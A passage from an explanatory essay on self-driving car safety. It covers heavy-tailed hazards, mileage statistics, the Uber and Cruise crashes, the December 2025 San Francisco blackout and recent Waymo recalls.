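| Dangerous situations met in testing | About 100 | About 100 |
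| Different kinds among them | Usually all 20 | Nearly 100 |
| Fall in risk after the fixes | About 99% | About 0.5% |

The two developers do the same amount of work and file similar numbers of reports. Afterwards, the car in City A is almost free of danger. In City B, nearly every report concerns a new kind of hazard, and 19,900 kinds remain. The developer there would have to drive about 700 million miles to halve the risk.

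Koopman and Widen's argument is conditional. If the tail is heavy, developers might be unable to find enough hazards before deployment. The incidents they collect look like City B. Besides the wet concrete and the tape, they include one in which a robotaxi tracked the front half of an articulated bus, ignored the back half and drove into it. But a dozen unusual incidents don't establish the shape of a distribution, particularly since unusual incidents get more attention. The injury rates of present fleets don't establish it either, because they measure total risk, not the number of different hazards behind it.

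The table is also based on the assumption that each fix removes only one kind of hazard. If the developer responds to the bus by training the car to handle long vehicles that bend, the fix probably helps with trams and road trains too. A fix that made the car avoid any solid object, familiar or not, might remove thousands of kinds at once. So how heavy the tail is depends partly on how general the fixes are.

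### Estimating what is still unseen

A developer can get some idea of which city it is in by applying the Good-Turing estimate to its own records. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it to his wartime colleague Alan Turing.

Suppose a company has logged 1,000 unusual events and sorted them into kinds, and 120 of the events are the only one of their kind. Now take any event out of the log and ask whether another like it remains. For 880 of them, one does. For the other 120, nothing similar is left, so each would have been new to somebody who had seen only the remaining 999. If the next event comes from the same source as the others, the chance that it will be of a new kind is roughly

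(kinds seen exactly once) / (all events) = 120 / 1,000 = 12%

About 12% of near-future events will therefore be of kinds not yet in the log. This share falls as the log grows. In City A, the 100 events from testing would typically include at most one singleton, giving an estimate of about 1% or less. In City B, nearly all would be singletons, giving an estimate close to 100%.

It is remarkable that a log can say anything about what is missing from it, but the estimate has weaknesses:

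- It depends on how finely the company sorts events. If "animal in road" is one kind, a loose ostrich is nothing new. If each species is a kind, it is.
- It assumes that the future resembles the past, so a log from Phoenix is a poor guide to a winter in Minneapolis.
- It predicts how often new kinds will appear, but not how many people they will hurt.
- It can count only events that somebody noticed.

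The last weakness, perhaps the worst for an automated car, is that a system can be completely ignorant of something relevant and not detect the gap in its knowledge. Burton and McDermid (2023) call this "ontological uncertainty" in *Closing the gaps*. If a car mistakes a person for a shadow and misses them by luck, its log will show nothing wrong. Burton and McDermid conclude that people can resolve this uncertainty only with measures from outside the system, such as an observer or a second set of sensors.

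### What millions of miles can prove

Instead of following a list of rules, a company might show that its cars rarely kill anyone. This requires a lot of driving, and a short calculation shows how much.

Let p be the chance of a failure in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

To be 95% confident that p is below some limit, the developer needs a clean run so long that it would happen less than 5% of the time if p were above the limit. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives pn = 3.0, and so

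p = 3 / n

By the statistical rule of three, 3,000 miles with no failure would justify 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one per 1,000 miles.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the calculation to deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US road death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance an automated fleet would have to drive without a fatal failure to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have needed about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the fleet's fatality rate to within 20% would have taken about 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't prove the cars were safe by test driving them before selling them.

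Their first figure now looks reachable because companies have put the cars into service and recorded their mileage. Waymo reported 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025 and nearly 200 million in February 2026. Extrapolating from those two reports, rather than from a published total, suggests that it passed 275 million around the middle of 2026 and 300 million before October. In China, Baidu reported more than 140 million driverless kilometres, or about 87 million miles, by late 2025. The two companies' totals can't simply be added together because they come from different systems on different roads.

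The great advantage of mileage over a list is that the bound of 3/n covers every cause of failure, including those nobody has thought of, because a death from an unlisted hazard counts like any other. But somebody has to decide what counts as a failure. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car, and a person in another vehicle died. If every fatal crash counts, the run isn't free of failures. If only crashes that the automated car caused count, the American rate of 1.09 is the wrong comparison, because it includes deaths regardless of who caused them.

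Mileage is also much less informative about particular hazards than about the total. A hazard that occurs once in a billion miles has only about a 26% chance of appearing in 300 million, so a fleet that had driven that far in City B would still not have met nearly three quarters of such hazards there. Waymo's experience loosely fits this. The flooded road of April 2026 and the hidden police officer of May, neither especially unusual on a street, both came after its mileage had reached nearly 200 million.

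Finally, the calculation assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues objected that software updates alter the car. Each new city also brings hazards that the car did not meet in its earlier miles. A long record is good evidence of how the car will perform in similar driving, but weaker evidence once the software or surroundings change.

### Tempe, March 2018

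The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg met a hazard that was common, not rare. On the night of 18 March 2018 the car, a Volvo with a safety driver on board, was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) on a wide road in Tempe. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

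1. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 110 metres away, and classified her as a vehicle.
2. Over the next four seconds or so, the classification switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". At each switch the software discarded her earlier positions, so it never worked out that she was moving steadily across the road. Depending on the label, it expected her to stay still or to continue along her lane.
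3. With 1.2 seconds left, it classified her as a bicycle in the car's path and recognised the danger. But Uber had programmed it to hold back emergency action for one second, because the developers were worried about false alarms.
4. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and began to slow down. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

When an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, its software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that the software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver was looking at a phone, and the NTSB concluded that the driver's failure to watch the road was the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision among the contributing factors.

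The sensors detected a person pushing a bicycle while the car still had 110 metres in which to stop. At 44 mph, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 28 metres. The failure lay in the software's categories, each of which had its own assumption about how things in that category move. A person pushing a bicycle is a borderline case of both "pedestrian" and "bicycle", and the software had no way to act sensibly while the classification was unresolved.

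The Uber crash in Tempe is evidence that an ordinary omission can be fatal when a system can respond properly only to what it has identified. It doesn't prove that lists can't be complete. Uber's list left out people crossing away from intersections, but any competent list would have included them, because about three quarters of American pedestrian deaths happen there, according to NHTSA.

### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

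Because nothing in the Tempe car broke, a technical standard about faulty parts would not have been much help. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with this kind of failure. It covers what the industry calls the safety of the intended functionality, meaning dangers from a system that works as designed but whose design or sensors aren't good enough for the situation. The standard sorts scenarios into four groups, here with invented examples apart from the last:

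| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Following a lorry on a dry motorway | Low sun that blinds a camera, in a test report awaiting a fix |
| **Unknown** | An odd junction that nobody studied but the car would handle | For Uber's developers in 2018, a person pushing a bicycle across mid-block |

A developer deals with known unsafe scenarios by improving the car or narrowing its operational design domain (ODD), for instance by keeping it off the road at sunset. The developer then searches for unknown unsafe scenarios through analysis, simulation and driving, and each one found becomes a known scenario. This work continues until the developer can argue that the remaining risk from unknown unsafe scenarios is acceptably low.

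Burton and McDermid point out that the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical criterion for how low is low enough. They think some unknown "triggering conditions" will inevitably remain in complex systems, especially those that arise from several features of the car and the street acting together. In their view, engineers should therefore aim for resilience, the ability to absorb events nobody foresaw, as well as robustness against the events on the list.

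Simon Burton, then at the car supplier Bosch, asked in the University of York's *Bounding the open context* (2020) how anyone knows that they have understood the environment well enough to identify every critical situation. He proposed starting with a restricted set of scenarios and widening it as confidence grows, but warned that restrictions add risks of their own. A car that may drive itself only in certain light must measure the light continuously, and that measurement can fail. Restrictions can also make the car leave its limits more often, and each time it must hand over to a human driver, which is itself risky.

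Koopman and Widen object to the idea that a vehicle is safe once each identified hazard has been reduced to a tolerable level, which they say is how carmakers work in practice. ISO 26262, the standard on electronic faults, does not explicitly require anyone to add up the remaining risks. A thousand hazards that each kill one person per 100 billion miles might all look tolerable individually, but together they kill one per 100 million, which is close to the American average for all driving. ISO 21448 also covers unknown hazards, but it still depends on developers finding enough of them before release, which may not be possible when the hazards have a heavy tail.

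Koopman and Widen would instead define safety as meeting a set of constraints throughout the vehicle's life. One would be low total risk, and others could forbid unacceptable patterns of harm, such as pedestrian deaths doubling while overall road deaths halve. This is an improvement because a limit on total risk covers hazards that nobody has named. But it doesn't fully solve the problem, because somebody still has to list the constraints. Koopman and Widen acknowledge this when they mention requirements that will come from court decisions not yet made.

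### A concession in a driver-assistance regulation

Rule-makers sometimes admit that full compliance may be impossible. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024; EU document 2024/2689) covers systems that steer, brake and accelerate while a human driver supervises. A system that starts manoeuvres itself, such as lane changes, must be designed to follow national traffic rules when it does so. But according to the regulation's introduction, compliance "might not be fully achievable", either for these manoeuvres or for those that the driver confirms.

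The drafters give a narrower reason than any of the arguments above. They blame the complexity and variety of traffic rules in different countries, which enough lawyers and programmers could in principle overcome. They do not blame the endless variety of situations on the street, although they note separately that these systems are not designed to handle every situation.

The wording of the requirements reflects the limits of rules. The system must meet a "shall" requirement in every relevant test. Where success may not always be possible or appropriate, the system "shall aim to" comply. Where performance is hard to test directly, the system "shall be designed to" comply, and an assessor examines the design.

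The regulation relies on the driver to compensate when the system falls short in following traffic rules. It also warns that drivers supervise less as a system improves, because they come to trust it. The Tempe crash is an extreme example of what can happen when drivers supervise too little, although that car was a prototype for a higher level of automation. A fully driverless car has no driver to compensate, so whoever approves it has to find another remedy or accept the shortfall.

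### One rule for endless cases

A rule can cover situations it doesn't name, so the fact that no list of situations is complete doesn't prove that rules can't cover every situation. For example, a rule could require a vehicle to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance that is certain to stay clear. That rule applies to a parade float, a loose ostrich, a person pushing a bicycle, and obstacles nobody has yet imagined. Section 3 of Germany's traffic regulations already imposes a similar duty to drive slowly enough to stop within the visible stretch of road.

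Hart helps to explain why a rule like this can succeed. He thought that fixed rules work where one feature of a situation matters so much that the circumstances rarely change our view of it. His example was killing, where exceptions such as self-defence are few and fairly easy to state. Hitting things with a car is similar, because a developer can know that driving into an object is almost always wrong without knowing what the object is.

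The cost is speed. If a car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s², the rule gives these limits:

| Distance certain to stay clear | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 3 metres | 13 km/h |
| 10 metres | 30 km/h |
| 23 metres | 50 km/h |
| 50 metres | 78 km/h |

Suppose a rule requires a self-driving car to go slowly enough to stop before hitting anyone who might step into its path. On an empty road with a good view, the rule wouldn't slow the car. On a street lined with parked vans, a child could step out 3 metres ahead, and a strict reading would limit the car to 13 km/h. At that speed, a 5-kilometre trip would take 23 minutes, compared with 6 minutes at 50 km/h. Few passengers would pay for that, and some would drive themselves instead, perhaps less safely.

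Developers therefore settle for "likely to stay clear", much as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) assumes a limit on how hard the car ahead can brake. Each relaxation makes the car more useful but leaves out some cases that the strict rule would have covered. Burton suggests adapting general rules like those in RSS to particular scenarios, such as wet roads.

A car that brakes for every unidentified object will also brake for steam and plastic bags, and the driver behind may not expect it. Uber held back emergency action for one second because it worried about such false alarms. In Tempe, a strict version of the rule would probably have saved Herzberg, since the car detected her from 110 metres away and needed about 42 metres to respond and stop at 6 m/s². But to follow that rule, the car would have had to assume that anything beside its lane might move into it, and so slow for nearly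 every pedestrian on a pavement.

No single general rule covers every kind of harm. A car can follow a rule to keep enough distance to stop before any obstacle and still sink into wet concrete, because there is no obstacle in its way. A second rule, against driving on any surface the car can't identify, would address this, but it might also stop the car at the first patch of fresh snow.

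## What the machine does when no rule applies

Stopping at a patch of fresh snow is at least a definite action. Any set of rules becomes complete, in a formal sense, if its author adds one last line:

If C₁, do A₁. If C₂, do A₂. (And so on.) Otherwise, stop.

The car always has an instruction, because it stops whenever a situation meets none of the listed conditions. This covers situations nobody anticipated, such as a parade float or a loose ostrich, but stopping may not be safe. A halted metro train is usually safe because the signalling keeps other trains away from it. A car stopped in an intersection has no similar protection, and it may block an ambulance behind it.

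The last line also takes effect only if the software recognises that none of the other conditions holds. The robotaxi that drove into wet concrete had presumably classified the concrete as road, so another rule applied and the instruction to stop did not take effect. That instruction is also vague, because it doesn't specify how hard to brake, where to stop or when to start moving again.

### From doubt to a standstill

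Philip Koopman told Fortune that developers generally program autonomous vehicles to stop and request remote assistance when the software can't determine what to do. This can happen because of a fault in the car, conditions outside its operational design domain (ODD), or a scene that the software can't interpret with enough confidence. Faults are the easiest to detect because the car's computers can constantly check its equipment. Misread scenes are harder to detect because the software may assign high confidence to a wrong interpretation.

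When no rule applies, the car contacts a person. At Waymo, this remote operator can signal the safest action to the car but doesn't drive it, and the car typically follows the advice, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Only a US team that handles crashes and other safety incidents could move a stopped car remotely, the company said in The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars if the whole fleet is out. About half of them work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

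Distance delays both the video and the reply. At 50 km/h a car covers 14 metres in a second, so the delay would matter a great deal if remote staff steered the car, but much less if the car is stopped and waiting for advice. The advice can also be wrong. Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies in early 2026, and all of them claimed that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. His office says a National Transportation Safety Board investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this.

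If the car can't continue, it has to reach a minimal risk condition. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, published a scale of "degraded states" that shows how the choice can depend on what still works:

| State | What is wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault that needs a mechanic | Carries on until the end of the shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns to the depot |
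| 3 | A fault that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over to a safe place at the roadside |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually on the backup system and steers clear of places such as intersections |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The scale is sensible, but it means the cars with the worst faults stop in the worst places. A car in state 5 may stop in the middle of a junction, and that still counts as a minimal risk condition.

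The law professor Bryant Walker Smith has pushed for four years to limit how bad a stopping place can be and still count as a "minimal risk condition" (*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*). The definition affects how cars are classified because, in the industry's common vocabulary, a level 4 system reaches a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over. Smith says that a car that simply pauses in a live lane to wait for remote advice, in a way that a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3.

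### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 pm, a Cruise car with nobody aboard and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a green light. A woman was crossing the far side of the intersection against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and then paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her at 18.6 mph.

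The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed what happened next in a technical report that Cruise commissioned and filed with a state regulator (Cruise, 2024). The times here also draw on *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), an independent analysis of the same material.

| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car detects a collision and classifies it as a side impact |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
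| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over, dragging her underneath |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| About 5 | Remote staff connect and see the car already pulling over |
| 5.8 | The software detects that one rear wheel has turned by a different amount from the others, and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet (6 metres) from its first stop |

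Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which the company sent to NHTSA, explains that Cruise designed its cars to pull over out of traffic after many collisions and to stay where they were after others. The choice depended on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed.

The software worked out the point of impact from its latest tracking data. The woman was lying low in front of the car, where the lidar sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The tracking data therefore placed her beside the car, and the collision system recorded a side impact. In response, the car made what Cruise called an outermost lane stop, which meant moving to the edge of the road. If the system had recorded a frontal impact with a person, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there.

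Even then, it didn't need to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software didn't classify the spot as a proper place to stop.

Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault that could have contributed. The car had a rule for side impacts and followed it, so "otherwise, stop" never applied. Cruise had in one respect avoided the mistake that Uber's developers made before the crash in Tempe. Its collision system treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable person, so it made no difference that the software kept losing its classification of the woman as a pedestrian. The error about her position was enough to cause the wrong response.

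The dragging ended because of a check meant to detect trouble with the car's own motion, not to detect pedestrians. The car never identified the woman after hitting her, although a side camera had her legs in view throughout. Koopman notes that without that check, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

People disagree about the first impact. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it. Koopman points out that, by Exponent's own calculation, the car could have avoided the woman altogether if it had begun braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The car began braking only a quarter of a second before impact. There is no disagreement about the second movement. Exponent says an alert driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without investigating.

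Koopman thinks the car should not move at all until the position of every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone who may be under the car, is unambiguous. He also recommends a short wait for remote staff after any collision. In this case the wait would have caused little delay, since they connected within about five seconds and could see and hear what had happened. He suspects the design was partly a response to public criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic, which gave the company a reason to move stopped cars out of the way quickly.

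A rule that a car must never move after a collision would be too strict, because the car may have stopped on a level crossing or next to a burning vehicle. It is better to require a person to look before the car moves, and this rule could be made definite enough for an inspector to check against the car's records.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and said the update would have kept the car still. It estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet the size of Waymo's, which now drives more than 4 million miles a week, would have such a collision every 2.5 to 25 weeks. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, after the recall and after Cruise had ceased operations (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2025).

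### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A rule that requires a person to look first works only if someone is free to look. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. The outage began just after 1 pm and peaked two hours later, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025).

Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day under a rule that treats each one as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and go in turn. The cars could also request confirmation from remote staff before crossing. Waymo says it added these checks as a precaution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages. This time, requests arrived faster than staff could answer, and cars stood at intersections waiting for a reply.

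Just over 800 Waymo cars entered the area affected by the power outage between noon and 11 pm, and the company's data show 1,593 stoppages there, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that each stoppage lasted at least two minutes. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure appears to count stoppages, and some cars stopped more than once. In at least 63 cases, someone had to come and retrieve the car.

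The authority also says that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services. They held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked fire crews heading to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative had told the state regulator in January that a "small number of instances" of obstruction occurred.

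### Why the queue grew

A remote service that copes easily on most days can fail within minutes, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose that 800 cars each need help once every four hours on average, for unrelated reasons. That makes 200 requests an hour, and chance alone would almost never push the total above 250. If 15 staff are on duty and each can handle 60 requests an hour, together they can handle 900, so the service might well seem overstaffed.

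In a blackout the reasons are no longer unrelated. Every car in the area meets dark signals at once, and because the cars all run the same software, they all send the same kind of request. Suppose the total rises to 2,000 an hour:

2,000 − (15 × 60) = 1,100

The backlog grows by 1,100 requests an hour, so after 15 minutes, 275 cars are waiting. The last of them will be stopped for about 18 minutes.

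The queue wouldn't keep growing that fast, because a car that is waiting sends no new requests. The 2,000 requests an hour came from 800 moving cars, or 2.5 from each. The queue levels off when 440 cars are standing and 360 are driving, because 360 moving cars send 900 requests an hour, which is as many as the staff can answer. At that point more than half the fleet is blocking the road, and each request takes about 29 minutes.

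The company could get rid of the queue by increasing its staff from 15 to 34, most of whom would have little to do on an ordinary day. It could also change the software so that cars send 55% fewer requests, or take cars off the road early. Koopman told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble, and he called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo said it didn't do so because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations.

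Koopman's distinction is fair, but the software decided when to send a request, and a car that waits in a live lane for an answer is following its programming. The software and the staffing each looked reasonable alone. Human drivers also make mistakes at dark signals, but they don't all depend on the same 15 people for an answer.

Smith suggests that poor handling of the queue may have made things worse. Some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might need to free one particular car before advice to the others would help. A system that treats each car as a separate case could answer the wrong one first. He also points out that the cars could have received no remote advice if the power cut had taken down all wireless communications. An earthquake could be worse than the blackout, because it could bring dark signals, damaged roads and a dead network together.

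### What Waymo and California changed

Wang reports that Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional outage. At a city hearing in March 2026, one of the company's product directors said this means cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo also told the hearing that it had introduced a triage system for urgent problems and given its hotline staff more training. According to SFCTA, it declined to say how many cars each remote operator covers or when it would have more capacity.

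The message to the fleet is a good remedy for the next blackout because it keeps cars from needing to send requests. However, it covers only a kind of event that has already happened. A flood or a wildfire would create different uncertainties, and cars would again send their requests at the same time. The message also removes a check that Waymo once thought worth having. If confirmations sometimes stopped a car from making a bad crossing, the cars must now handle those cases correctly on their own. Waymo hasn't published how often that happened.

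Under regulations adopted in April 2026, the California DMV has approached the problem by requiring companies to respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can also electronically order cars to leave or avoid an area, and companies must clear them from an emergency zone within two minutes of such an order, as KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026).

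The 30-second requirement is a rule in the full sense, and it works in an open environment because nobody has to predict the emergency and telephone records show whether the company complied. Waymo would plainly have broken it on 20 December. But a company could meet the requirement by hiring more people for the hotline while its cars waited just as long for remote advice. The two-minute limit therefore probably helps the ambulance more, though it is much harder to meet when hundreds of cars are blocking one another.

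Unless regulators test a company beforehand, they will find out whether it can meet these limits in a large emergency only when one happens. A 2025 paper co-written by the law professor Matthew Wansley and quoted by Smart Cities Dive says regulators should require robotaxi companies to take part in simulated emergencies. A simulation could combine a surge of requests, a failed network and blocked streets at once, and it would cost far less than discovering the weakness during an earthquake.

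### The case for stopping anyway

On city streets, stopping is still usually the best default. The energy of a crash rises with the square of the speed, so a car that has slowed from 50 km/h to 10 km/h has lost 96% of its energy even if it then hits something. Stopping also gives a person time to look at the scene, and other drivers understand it.

The Cruise crash on balance supports this view. The car was right to stop, but it started again a twentieth of a second later, which caused the dragging. Similarly, in the crash of May 2026, the car correctly stopped for the police officer, then moved off when it lost sight of the officer. In both cases, a stricter default of staying put until a person or a clear signal releases the car would have prevented the worst of the harm.

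The alternative in a blackout is to let the car guess. If a car in doubt at a dark signal guessed wrong once in 1,000 crossings, it would drive into the path of other traffic about seven times in 7,000 crossings. Many people would accept a lot of congestion to avoid that. SFCTA's summary of the March 2026 hearing on the blackout lists delays and blocked emergency crews, but no collisions. However, a patient can die in a delayed ambulance, and a count of crashes would not include that death.

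Stopping gives less protection when the surrounding traffic is faster. A driver going 30 km/h who comes upon a stationary robotaxi can usually brake or steer around it. At 100 km/h the driver needs far more distance to do either, and a car that hits the robotaxi without braking has about 11 times the kinetic energy it would have at 30 km/h.

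## What happens when a mapped road changes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways without a driver in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix, CBS News reports. A year later, California ordered Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways because they kept driving into lanes that road crews had closed. Apart from the speed and such closures, freeways should suit robotaxis, because their lanes and ramps stay where the map has them and the law keeps pedestrians and cyclists off almost all of them.

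The most detailed public record of how Waymo's cars cope with such changes is in its recall filings. When a manufacturer in the United States finds a safety defect, it has to tell NHTSA how many vehicles are affected, what is wrong, when it found out and what it will do. Waymo owns the whole fleet and can update it remotely, so no car has to visit a garage. The cars also run much the same software, so one recall tends to cover nearly all of them. Five recalls filed between December 2025 and November 2026 concern a temporary change to a road or to what drivers may do on it:

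| Recall | Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Known events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084 | December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on while a school bus was still signalling traffic to stop | 12 citations |
| 26E026 | May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for a flooded lane, then drove into it | 1 |
| 26E035 | June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | 6 in Phoenix, 7 in the Bay Area |
| 26E086 | November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 11 |
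| 26E087 | November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off after losing sight of the officer who had stopped the car | 1 crash |

NHTSA's form has a field for the cause of the defect. Waymo left it blank in its school-bus, flood and construction-zone filings, so any explanation has to come from other parts of the form.

### School buses

On an undivided road, American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until the signals end. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around such a bus, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). According to NHTSA, the car had approached from a side street to the right of the bus. It stopped, then drove across the front of the bus near children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm.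 ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* reports Waymo's explanation that the lights and the stop sign weren't visible from the car's angle.

The recall concerned a different fault. Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025 it released software that used a new method to predict other road users' intentions. A car running this software could stop correctly for a school bus, calculate that it was holding the bus up, and drive on to clear the way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September and says it knew of no collisions.

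Waymo changed its software so that staying put for a school bus with its signals on now ranks above getting out of its way. It had updated every affected car by 17 November 2025 and believed they then handled these situations better than human drivers do, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents to NHTSA that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

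On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent its remote assistance service a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, according to preliminary findings by the National Transportation Safety Board reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The car had handled its uncertainty much as its designers intended, but the agent made a mistake. A Waymo car can therefore break the same rule because it can't see the signals, ranks its duties wrongly or gets bad advice from a person, and the new ranking corrects only the second of these causes.

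In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the recall had worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents came after the remedy, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

The evidence on both sides has limits. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, and nearly a year passed between the fix and the query, so most incidents could have come after the fix even if it had greatly reduced their rate. Still, a successful fix should have brought the number of incidents close to zero. A car gets a citation only if an officer or a camera catches it, and schools close for much of the summer. Not counting the summer break, the fleet still went about five months without a citation while it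 was growing. Most likely, the November 2025 fix was inadequate and later changes helped.

### Water of unknown depth

The flood recall followed a single event on 20 April 2026, when an empty car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio during extreme weather, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and continued at reduced speed.

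Of these recalls, this one is the closest to a case where a rule was missing. The filing mentions no barrier or closure sign, so the only rule left to apply is the general duty to drive with care. Deciding whether to stop is also difficult for a machine, because cameras and lidar detect the surface of the water much better than its depth, and a car that stopped at every large puddle would be impractical in the rain. But this car had already detected the danger, and Waymo didn't explain why it only slowed down. The software may have underestimated the depth. It may also have accounted for the danger of stopping on a fast road, where a driver behind might not expect it.

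On the same day, as an interim remedy, Waymo barred its cars from more places and weather conditions in which they were likely to meet a flooded higher-speed road. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told the company to file an amended report describing the final remedy. The interim remedy may not have been enough. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, although some of these may have been lower-speed streets that the recall didn't cover.

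### Cones and closure signs

The construction-zone recall began with incidents in Phoenix, where one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into construction zones. The closures were planned, so somebody had a record of them before the cars arrived. The cars didn't recognise the signs, and whatever their maps contained didn't keep them off the ramps. The collision between a driverless truck and a water cart in an Australian mine had a similar cause, in that one party's record of the road was more up to date than the other's.

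Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its information about closures and its response to them. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into an active construction zone. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade says his car sped up when it came to merging lanes, construction signs and police lights on a ride that month. Police chased it before it left the freeway.

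In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software put too high a priority on avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" didn't recognise the construction zone. These are different faults. A car that drives through the cones to get away from a merging truck has ranked two dangers wrongly, but it can only rank them if it has registered the cones as a closure. Waymo didn't say how many of the seven cars had each fault.

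Waymo stopped freeway driving again on 19 May, decided on a recall on 8 June, and began updating the cars on 16 June. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better and rank them above other freeway hazards. It also slowed a car down when it detected a possible construction zone, a sensible precaution because it doesn't require a definite identification. The company also arranged for better warning of planned closures and more remote assistance. Freeway service began to return on 25 June, and all the cars had the update by 29 June.

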